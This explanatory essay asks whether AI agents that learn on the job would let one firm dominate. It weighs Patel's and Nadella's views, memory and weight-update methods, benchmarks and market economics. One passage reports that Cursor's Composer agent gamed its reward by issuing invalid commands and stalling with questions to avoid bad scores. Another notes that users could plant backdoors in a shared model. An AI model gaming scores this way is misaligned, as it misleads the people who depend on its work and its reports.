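# Would AI agents that learn on the job produce a winner-take-all market?

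## The argument that learning on the job gives one firm an unbeatable lead

Continual learning means that an AI system improves in a lasting way from being used after release. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini improve mainly when their developers replace them with newly trained versions. Developers now also sell agents, which are programs built on these models that carry out long jobs, such as writing software, with little supervision. If agents learned from those jobs as employees do, the firm with the most agents at work would gather the most experience. Some writers expect that firm to improve fastest, win more customers and gather still more experience, until nobody could catch it. This loop is called the deployment flywheel.

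### Frozen models and learning agents

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns input text into output text. During training, the developer's software adjusts these numbers until the output is good enough to sell. After release, every customer uses a copy of the same numbers, which stay fixed however many conversations the model has. The startup Noeri, which wants to build a different kind of AI, describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen", in a passage that Jack Clark quoted in his AI newsletter.

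A frozen model can still learn within a session, because it reads the whole conversation before each reply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), the best-known proponent of the argument about learning on the job, described writing an essay with a model. The model's first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote one and explained why, and the model's next suggestions were good. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

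Developers work around this by having the model keep notes from one session to the next. Patel doubts that notes are enough. He compares this approach to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after a mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. However long the notes become, no student plays well on a first attempt, because each player has to build up the skill through practice.

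The line between the two kinds of system need not be sharp. In a comment under the same essay, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* described a halfway stage in which a developer gives its model a little extra training, partly on records of real work, every week and later every day, which would be a clumsy form of continual learning.

Learning on the job would by itself only bring software level with people. Human firms learn from their work too, and no consultancy has taken over its industry by employing the most consultants. Consultants pass on some of what they learn to colleagues, slowly, through talk and supervision, and take the rest with them when they leave. Copies of a model, however, all start from the same weights. The developer can collect the records of what every copy did, train one central model on them, and send the result back out to all the copies. In *Thoughts on AI progress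 (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) credits Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, with a version of this idea in which agents do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model.

Ten thousand agents that each work for a month accumulate more than 800 years of working experience. With pooled learning, where what agents learn from some customers improves the product for all of them, the next copy would start with the benefit of all that experience. Much of it would be repetitive, but the number of copies could also make up for slow learning. One commenter on Patel's December essay argued that even if AI needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, it could still learn the job sooner if a developer had tens of thousands of copies collecting data. The commenter added that this would not work for every kind of experience, since nobody can send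 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

### Where the argument came from, and how Patel has moved

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* argued that the advantage of AI workers comes less from their intelligence than from being digital, which lets a firm copy and merge them. His June 2025 essay added learning on the job. It proposed a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion," in which copies of one model spread through the economy, each learns its job, and the developer combines the lessons, so that a single AI learns every job at once. This would not require AI systems to design their own smarter successors, as most writing about an "intelligence explosion" imagines. Patel thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly without any further advance in algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that it might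 not be so quick if learning efficiently from few examples takes a great deal of computing power.

That essay was about what AI could do and barely covered who would own the market. Patel raised that question with Microsoft's chief executive in November 2025, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Nadella had been saying that Microsoft could always substitute one company's model for another's. Patel asked whether that would still matter once a leading model had learned every job in the economy and the rest had not.

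Nadella agreed that if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop." But he denied that the world looks like this, saying that programmers use several models, and more of them every day. He compared models to databases, which companies keep buying in different kinds for different uses even though people keep asking whether one product could serve every purpose. He expected continual learning to bring some advantage of scale, which he called "data liquidity", but doubted that any one model would have it in every field, country and customer segment at the same time.

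Microsoft rents out computing infrastructure for many companies' models, so Nadella has a commercial reason to favor a market with many models. His observation about programmers is still easy to check. But it describes a market where most models don't learn on the job, and Patel asked what happens once they do.

A few weeks later, Patel himself took a position closer to Nadella's. In his December essay he repeated the "game set match" line and agreed that it would hold if somebody suddenly and fully solved continual learning. He did not expect that to happen, so he did not expect runaway gains for the first developer to get continual learning working. He gave three reasons.

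He expected continual learning to improve gradually, as learning from examples in a model's input has done since OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. He thought human-level performance was perhaps five to ten years off. Once one lab had a first version working, the others would try it, work out how it was built, copy it and improve it slightly.

Returns would also diminish as a firm deployed more agents. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would each learn less, and Patel doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

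The last reason was that people had predicted runaway leads before, from users' engagement with chatbots and from synthetic data (training text that models generate), yet competition had only become fiercer. Patel guessed that staff poaching, rumor or reverse engineering kept erasing the leads, but did not claim to know which. This is the weakest of the three reasons as a forecast, because the earlier predictions involved models that did not learn durably from their users.

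The emphasis was different by August 2026, when Patel wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training. He argued that the best model would attract more work and harder work, get more feedback from it, and improve further. He also predicted a "clear moat" for the leading labs, meaning something that keeps competitors from taking their customers. Patel noted that he can currently start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent that had spent months learning about a company would be harder to replace, because switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one from scratch. Its supplier could therefore charge a good deal more.

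Patel thinks customers would see the trap but might accept it anyway, because the alternative is an agent that never improves. Labs might offer discounts to businesses that let the model train on their sessions, and withhold their best models from those that refuse. Labs would also feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner, since a model can't learn from customers until they use it.

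It is unclear how far Patel had changed his mind by August, because he did not revisit his three December reasons. He may have rejected them, or he may still think they limit the effect. The two essays are compatible, since a lead could become more valuable than it is today without becoming unbeatable. His moat also protects "leading AI labs", in the plural. Another of the eight predictions is that AI systems will become more diverse as different experience shapes them differently, which would be odd to expect if a single firm won. Patel put the claim that one firm becomes impossible to catch most strongly in a question to Nadella, and he has not defended it in that form since.

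In his most recent writing, Patel expects progress to come mainly from automating AI research. In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, brought his forecast of superintelligence forward to 2030 because he expects this automation soon. A firm could automate research on its own computers, even with few customers. Learning on the job would still matter, and Patel still counts its absence as a real handicap. Later that month, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor." He had used the same example in June 2025, when he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor with six months on the job would know his channel and his taste as well as a human would.

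### What "winner-take-all" means

A winner-take-all market here means one in which a single firm takes nearly all sales and rivals cannot win them back by offering a better product or a lower price. The second condition is much harder to observe than the first. People also use the phrase more loosely, often for any market with a big leader.

The first half concerns market share, a firm's portion of all sales in a market. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on AI agents and four suppliers take $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. Their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. To put one number on how concentrated such a market is, economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

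H = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index ranges from close to zero, for a market of countless tiny sellers, to 100², or 10,000, for a market with one seller. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. If the leader's share grew to 91 percent and the other three firms kept 3 percent each, the index would rise to about 8,300.

A high score on the index describes the market at one moment, so it cannot show whether a lead will last. Early in 2025, for example, Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, had revenue of around $500 million a year and no close competitors, according to figures that came up in Patel's interview with Nadella. By November its revenue had roughly doubled, but Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor had caught up, Codex was not far behind, and Copilot's share had dropped from well over half to under a quarter. Judged by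 the index alone, the market would have looked winner-take-all at the start of that year, but Microsoft's lead was temporary.

A large share is weaker still, since the firm with 40 percent in the example sells less than its three rivals combined. In an oligopoly, a few firms divide the market, and all of them can be very profitable without any one taking over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had this sort of market in mind when he compared AI labs to cloud computing providers, which sell similar services but still earn high margins. Patel attributed those margins to the time and expense of switching clouds. The moat he describes for AI would produce much the same market, in which several leading labs get rich and their customers are reluctant to leave.

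### The argument in six premises

To get from learning agents to a winner-take-all market, all of the following have to hold.

1. **Agents learn durably from use.** The improvement has to outlast the session and amount to more than a slightly better set of notes. If it does not, deployment still brings in revenue, but a lead rests on research, computing power and money, as it largely does now.

2. **What an agent learns in one place helps elsewhere, or it ties the customer to the supplier.** The first possibility is pooled learning. The second is customer-specific learning, which improves the product only for the customer it came from. If experience does neither, a supplier with a thousand customers has no advantage over one with ten in the contest for the next.

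3. **The gains do not flatten too soon.** If they do, a rival with a tenth of the leader's experience has an agent nearly as good, and the leader's extra millions of hours buy very little. Patel's millionth consultant belongs here.

4. **Rivals cannot obtain the knowledge another way.** They might hire the leader's staff, work out its methods, pay experts for training data, or train their own model on the outputs of the leader's, a technique called distillation. If any of these is cheap enough, the leader pays for the learning and the whole industry uses it. Nadella raised this worry on behalf of model companies, whose best work may be "one copy away" from becoming a commodity.

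5. **The experience keeps its value when the technology changes.** If a new kind of model makes old experience useless, every such change restarts the race, and the firm that led the last round may start level with everyone else.

6. **Better agents win enough extra work to widen the gap.** If customers barely respond to quality, or split their orders among suppliers on purpose, the leader stays ahead without pulling away. Nadella's doubts about fields, countries and customer segments bear mostly on this step.

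The sixth premise needs its own support, because showing that use improves the product and a better product attracts more use does not settle whether one firm will dominate the market. Suppose a leader has done 10 percent more work than its rival and its agents are 2 percent better as a result. If being 2 percent better wins it 15 percent more new work than the rival gets, its percentage lead grows with each turn of the loop. If it wins only 5 percent more, that lead shrinks, even though the loop is still operating.

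The second premise also covers two cases, because agents' learning can be pooled across customers or specific to each one. Pooled learning improves the leader's product even for people who have never bought it, so one firm could take nearly the whole market. Customer-specific learning mostly helps a supplier keep its existing customers, and it helps the second and third suppliers as much as the first. If only customer-specific learning works, the likely result is the profitable oligopoly, unless one firm signs up nearly everybody before the others arrive.

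Because the conclusion needs all six premises, moderate doubt about each can leave it unlikely. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the argument about a 26 percent chance. The premises are not really independent, because a learning technique that worked extremely well would make several of them more likely at once. A premise can also hold in one line of work and fail in another. Software agents might learn lessons that carry over to every customer, while agents in a hospital learn mostly how that hospital does things. A single firm could then dominate the first market while the second stayed open to competitors.

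## What deployed AI agents learn today and where the learning is stored

As of late 2026, agents learn from use mostly by keeping notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. By early December, no leading lab appeared to have announced a model that updates its weights as it works. The coding company Cursor has come closest, retraining its own models on live use several times a day.

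*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has a definition that covers all these cases. A system consists of its weights, θ, and a saved state, s, which is everything it keeps outside the weights, such as notes. At step n, an update rule U uses new experience, e, to change one or both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

With frozen weights, only s changes. Where the change goes largely decides who ends up holding the experience.

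| Where the experience goes | Who holds it | Can the customer move it to another supplier? | Does it help other customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes and searchable records | Whoever runs the memory store | Yes, if the customer can export the text | Only those who share the store |
| A small add-on to the weights for one customer | Usually the firm that hosts the model | Not to a different model | No |
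| A full private copy of the weights | Usually the firm that hosts the model | Only if the customer has the right to take the weights | No |
| The one model that everybody uses | The supplier | No | Yes |

### Notes and retrieved memory

The simplest approach leaves the model unchanged. Software saves text from past sessions, searches it when a new job comes in, and adds the relevant pieces to the model's input. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this on 97 simulated requests from bank customers, using a memory system made by the company they work for.

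In one experiment, an agent attempted each of 97 requests four times and had to find a bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. After each attempt it wrote down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent with the same documents but no memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory. Those are large gains, but the agent was repeating exactly the same requests, which real customers rarely do, and in the second case it had already received the answers to the requests it had failed.

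The study found that notes can help a model from a different supplier. The open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded 22 percentage points more often when it could read Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Claude gained about 7 points from Mistral's. Sharing notes may not always help, since Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's notes made another model worse.

Whether memory helps with new problems is harder to measure, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each agent with its past experience and again without it. They then worked out how much of the possible improvement the experience had delivered:

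gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent.

The best system tested on the benchmark achieved about that much. The benchmark covers six kinds of work, from forecasting sales to maintaining software. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and scores higher if it uses fewer searches. Partway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Across all six tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 percent when it had its whole history in its input, and 18.2 percent when it had a notepad that it edited itself. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them.

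Asawa and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2 percent and the full history gained 20.1 percent, both with wide margins of error. The most expensive memory system gained only 8.6 percent and cost about $63 a run, compared with $18 for the full history. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, so newer ones may do better. Each task also ran for only tens of problems, whereas an employee spends months learning a job.

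*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested newer models on 120 five-level chains of professional assignments. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished 23.3 percent of the chains. Feedback and a second try raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. These numbers are weaker evidence about learning, because a pass rate reflects both the skill a system started with and what it learned from experience, and a system that fixes an assignment after feedback may not do better on the next one.

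What an agent learns from experience also depends on how much people explain to it. In *AhaBench* (2026), a model learned a calculation from a person and then applied it to new inputs. It solved 94 percent of them when the person had supplied an explanation and code, and 6 percent when it had seen only a question and its answer. A lot of workplace experience is probably closer to the second case. An agent that processes invoices finds out which ones the manager approved, but often not why.

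### Private weights for one customer

A supplier can also change the weights for a single customer. The cheap way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Take a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing W, the supplier trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The customer's version of the model then uses

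W + BA

The two thin tables together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as the original. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way, as Transformer reported.

An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular model's weights, so it is useless with a rival's model and goes out of date when the supplier releases a new model. A firm that kept the records used to train its adapter could use them to train a new one elsewhere, at some cost.

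Adapters can store only a limited amount, and greatly changing what a model can do may require changing all of its weights. The customer then needs a full private copy of the model, which is much more expensive to run. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, worked out why in his episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. One reading can serve many conversations at once, so its cost per conversation falls as more of them share it. The arithmetic grows with each conversation. The chips work efficiently once the arithmetic takes at least as long as the reading. If B is the number of conversations or agent runs in progress together, the two times are:

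reading time = total parameters / reading speed

arithmetic time = B × active parameters / arithmetic speed

Active parameters are the ones that the model actually uses for a given token, since many large models use only part of themselves each time. Setting the two times equal gives:

B = (arithmetic speed / reading speed) × (total parameters / active parameters)

Pope put the first ratio at about 300 for most current chips. For DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, he put the second at 8, which gives a batch of 300 × 8 = 2,400. That is probably low, because Pope also said that the model has about 700 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, which gives a ratio of 19 and a batch of roughly 5,700. Patel describes the efficient batch as "> 2,400", which fits either calculation.

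A person running one conversation would need all that reading for a single token. On the simple formula, this could cost 2,400 times as much per token as a full batch. Pope spoke of a thousandfold difference, and Patel estimates a penalty of 100 times or more. The true figure depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as the memory each conversation needs for its own history, and on how many agents the person runs. Someone running 24 agents at once would pay about 100 times the full-batch price, and a company running 2,400 would pay no penalty.

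Full private copies would therefore suit large organizations. Patel adds that the penalty applies only if adapters are not enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that one server can hold many adapters for the same frozen model and generate text for all their owners in a single batch. Training them together is harder. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) note in *tLoRA* that carelessly combining different training jobs on shared hardware can make them slower than running them separately. But if adapters can store what an agent needs to know about a small firm, the firm can have its own version at close to the normal price.

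The largest supplier gains much less by this calculation. A batch of 2,000 sequences, each producing about 64 tokens a second, generates about 128,000 tokens a second. Pope estimated from announcements he remembered that this was about a thousandth of Gemini's traffic in 2025. A supplier far smaller than Google could therefore keep its chips busy with one shared model.

### One model for everyone

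Only changes to the shared model reach every customer. Developers usually collect records of past sessions, filter them, and add them to the training data for the next release, which takes weeks or months. Cursor updates its shared model in hours using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever received a high score.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion produces a simple signal, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

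0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 percent. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If that 28 percent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes it less annoying to use but is far less than learning a job.

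*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights, and tests the new version before release. This cycle can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the gains were modest for so much data. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

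The model also found ways to earn good scores without doing good work. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with its coding assistant, where aiming for a high acceptance rate could favor many short, simple suggestions.

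Cursor's updates meet the first premise in a strict sense, since use changes the model's weights and the change lasts. Cursor holds the updated model, every user of the model gets the update, and no customer can take it to a competitor. Cursor says it made Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese lab Moonshot. A company with many users can apparently start this kind of learning from another developer's model instead of building a frontier model from scratch.

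These products still learn only a narrow range of things. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that every successful product of this kind has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would test whether the method works with much less data.

### Why updating the weights is hard

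A model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so changing them to teach it something new can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this by teaching a small model 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. The final model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts when each fact was taught by repeating two fixed wordings, and 46 percent when each was taught with 24 varied examples.

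Using varied examples to teach the later facts raised the score on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while changing how the earlier fact itself had been taught made no clear difference. This is a problem for a supplier that updates its model every day, because one careless update could undo many earlier ones that were done carefully.

Some methods do much better. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a memory of one million slots and changed only the few hundred slots most specific to each new piece of information. After the model was taught 1,000 trivia facts, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent for LoRA and 89 percent for changing all the weights. That model had its memory from the start, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added similar memory to models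 that had already finished training.

Google's Nested Learning instead uses some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." The models in both lines of research had around a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, so it is unclear how well the results carry over.

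A model that works in a changing world has to replace old beliefs as well as avoid forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model and found that none was good at everything. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved quickly on finance questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved to biology. Methods in which an earlier version of the model taught the next one kept more of what they had learned, but struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing facts, but noisy scores easily disrupted it.

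Another obstacle is that models need far more training examples than people do. They learn quickly from text in their input, but slowly through changes to their weights. Patel illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model. The model creates about 320 kilobytes of temporary data for each token in its input. During training, it stored an average of 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. This compares storage, not understanding, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests why a model might learn a lot during one customer's sessions and retain almost none of it afterward.

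One possible remedy is self-distillation. The model with the history of a long session acts as the teacher, and the same model without that history learns to match its predictions. This provides some training signal at each token, whereas reinforcement learning might provide only one score for the whole session. O'Neill and colleagues tried versions of this with their invented facts. With the best one, the model could answer 31 percent of questions about earlier facts, which was still worse than with ordinary training on varied examples.

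Many jobs also lack a usable score. A developer can have 1,000 copies of an agent attempt the same programming problem and see which attempts pass the tests, but nobody can argue the same court case 1,000 times. The result may arrive a year later, and it won't show which of the agent's decisions mattered. Users' comments can help, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply may imply several changes for different situations, or give no good reason for any lasting change. If a manager says an email to a client is too long, the agent has to work out whether that applies to all emails, emails to that client, or just this one.

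Finally, a shared model learns from malicious users and from customers with confidential information. Patel asks how a supplier would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input, but he gives no answer and no measurements of the risk. Cursor's tests before each release should catch a general decline in the model's performance, but they could easily miss a behavior that appears only after one particular phrase.

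Private information is difficult for a similar reason. A hospital can delete a note, but it can't easily find one patient's details among a model's billions of weights. O'Neill and colleagues also tested facts that their model could no longer answer any questions about. With the repetitive training, the model typically still kept 69 percent of the original increase in the probability it gave to the statement of the fact. The facts were invented and the model was small, but the result suggests that a supplier shouldn't assume information has been deleted when a model can no longer answer questions about it.

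### Combining copies that learned separately

In the "hive mind" version of the argument, the developer trains a central model on the records of every copy. An alternative is model merging, which combines the copies' weights directly. If every copy starts from the same weights, θ₀, and each copy's training changes them by some amount Δ, the merged model is:

θ₀ + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₖΔₖ

The numbers a₁ to aₖ set how much each of the k copies contributes to the merge. Merging takes little compute, and customers' raw records could stay in their own systems.

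Combining what copies of a model learn is difficult because they can change the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, work at a law firm raises it to 1.4, and work at a games studio lowers it to 0.6. Averaging the two returns the weight to 1.0 and erases both changes. One possible solution is to keep the changes separate. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version of this on updates made one after another. The model scored 46.7 percent on earlier facts with the separation and 44.4 percent without it, too small a difference to show that separation helped. Combining thousands of copies that trained at the same time may well be harder.

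Patel accepts that combining many customers' weights could be harder than updating one customer's, but he expects researchers to work out how eventually. Until then, a supplier can keep separate adapters and choose between them for each job, or it can go back to training on all customers' records if they agree to share them.

### Whether long context makes weight updates unnecessary

Some people think this work on weights is a distraction. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model might keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can take in at once, instead of in its weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that making existing systems bigger will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it." The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation.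 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that AI would transform the world even if models never learned continually.

The main objection is that long histories take up too much memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes that Pope gives for a chip in Nvidia's Rubin generation. An hour of video already uses about a million tokens. Newer designs compress this data heavily, though, and Patel doubts that model design is what holds continual learning back. He is more worried about whether models can use such long histories well. Dario Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones.

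Experiments have not settled whether text can store the kind of skill that comes only with practice. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents given their full history did at least as well as those using most memory systems, but the problem sequences were short and no methods that change the weights were tested. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that changing the instructions alone was not enough in most of its settings, but it used a small model. When its agents carried out chains of actions in web applications, written notes and weight training both helped. For now, text is a safer way than weight training to store a company's facts and procedures, because people can read, correct and delete it.

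If agents can learn a job well enough by keeping text notes, a customer that controls those notes can give them to another supplier's agent and keep much of what the first one learned. The supplier with the most agents would then have a smaller advantage, although it could still use its records to train its next model. If skills have to be trained into the model's weights, the supplier usually keeps them. A customer that leaves takes only the records, and a rival would have to use those to teach its own agent again.

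## Learning shared by all customers and learning about one customer

An agent that processes invoices for a furniture maker might learn in its first month that a popular accounting program rounds sales tax oddly, and that the company's finance director wants to see every shipping charge above $500. The supplier can use the tax lesson to improve the agent for everyone with that program, so it is pooled learning. Knowing the finance director's preference helps only the furniture maker, so it is customer-specific learning. Either kind would satisfy the second premise of the argument, but they lead to different markets.

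*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) gives examples of both kinds of learning. Google Maps improves its traffic forecasts for all drivers as more of them use it. Google's Nest thermostat learns what temperatures one household likes, which doesn't help other households.

### How learning differs from a network effect

The deployment flywheel is easily confused with a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each user because other people use it too. The classified-ads site Craigslist has a strong network effect. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, put its 2021 revenue at about $660 million, with 50 employees and a profit margin above 90 percent. The site has no ratings or reviews, and users can leave freely. But buyers and sellers stay even when a better site exists, because anyone who moved there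 alone would find no one to trade with.

If another vendor's AI agent does the work better, a company can switch to it without waiting for other customers to switch, and benefit the same day. A vendor with a lead in pooled learning therefore keeps its customers only as long as its product is better, or cheaper for its quality.

A network is worth little once its users leave, whereas an agent keeps the skills it learned from former customers. That makes a learning lead more durable in one way, but it also means that a rival can try to acquire the skills without first winning the users. Hagiu argues that buying data is easier than acquiring users, and that few incumbents have unique customer data. Learning also costs more to run than a network effect, because somebody has to collect, clean and secure the data, and fully automatic feedback is uncommon. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright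 (2021) conclude that learning from data need not create network effects, and that those it does create usually lock customers in less than ordinary network effects do.

| | Network effect | Pooled learning | Customer-specific learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the product gets better | Other people use it now | The supplier learned from present and past customers | The supplier learned from this customer |
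| Who benefits | Everyone on the network | Every customer, including new ones | That customer |
| What a customer loses by leaving alone | Contact with the other users | Any difference in quality | Everything the agent learned about it |
| Whom it tends to protect | The largest network | The firm with the best shared product | Every firm that already has customers |

Customer-specific learning creates a switching cost that grows with use. Suppose three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 percent of the hospitals in a country, and each agent has spent two years learning how its own hospitals work. The largest supplier has no advantage in winning over a rival's hospital, because its agent would know nothing about how that hospital works. All three suppliers are fairly safe from losing their hospitals, and a fourth would have to look for hospitals that haven't yet bought an agent. If each supplier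 instead pooled what its agents learned across hospitals, one that pulled ahead could win hospitals from the other two.

### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright's model covers both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm's experience raises what customers are willing to pay, whereas in older models of learning it lowered the firm's costs. The formulas here come from the 2020 working paper, and the published version appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2023.

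An incumbent, I, and an entrant, E, compete over an endless series of periods. Both have the same cost per customer, and each sets a new price in every period. A firm's product is worth

s + f(N)

to a customer, where s is its value without any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has sold, and f is its learning function. The function rises with experience until it reaches a ceiling. Both firms know all of this, including each other's learning function.

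A firm values future profits, but less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of a dollar that arrives one period from now. A firm with a δ of 0.9 is patient, and one with a δ of 0.5 is very impatient.

Suppose the incumbent can no longer improve its product, which is worth 14 in every period. The entrant's product starts at 11 and would improve in three equal steps to 16, but only if customers use it. In the first period, customers would choose the incumbent if both firms charged the same price. The incumbent can cut its price to its cost without losing money, so the entrant has to charge 3 less than the incumbent's cost to win customers.

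| Period | Incumbent's product | Entrant's product | Entrant's profit per customer if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 14 | 14.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 and every later period | 14 | 16 | 2 |

By selling below cost, the entrant buys experience. Whether the purchase pays depends on how much the later profits are worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9:

−3 − 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.81 × 0.33 + 0.729 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 10.65

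The entrant gains, so it takes the market despite starting with the worse product and less experience. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same sum is about −3.1, so the entrant stays out and the incumbent can charge 3 above cost forever.

The same answer comes from adding up the value of each product over time:

entrant at 0.9: 11 + 0.9 × 12.67 + 0.81 × 14.33 + 0.729 × 16 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 151

incumbent at 0.9: 14 / (1 − 0.9) = 140

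At 0.5, the entrant's product is worth about 25 and the incumbent's 28. In each case the firm that creates more value in total wins, and this is Hagiu and Wright's general result. They express it as a cutoff. The entrant wins every period if

s(E) − s(I) ≥ Δ

and otherwise the incumbent wins every period. Δ measures the incumbent's advantage from learning. Written compactly, it is

Δ = (1 − δ) × (L(I) − L(E))

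where L is the total value today of everything a firm's learning adds to its product if that firm wins from now on. To check the example, let both products be worth 10 without learning. The incumbent's learning then adds 4 in every period, while the entrant's adds 1, 2.67, 4.33 and then 6. At 0.9, Δ is 0.1 × (40 − 50.65), or about −1.07. The difference between the products without learning is zero, which is above the cutoff, so the entrant wins. At 0.5, Δ is 0.5 × (8 − 4.92), or about 1.54, and the incumbent keeps the market. The two firms are evenly matched at a discount factor of about 0.77.

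A low discount factor can also represent the risk that experience becomes useless. If each period brought a 20 percent chance that a new kind of model would wipe out both firms' learning and make them equal again, a patient firm's discount factor of 0.9 would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The entrant would then no longer find it worthwhile to pay for experience. Rapid technical change can therefore protect a leader from slow learners, even though each change could make the leader's experience useless.

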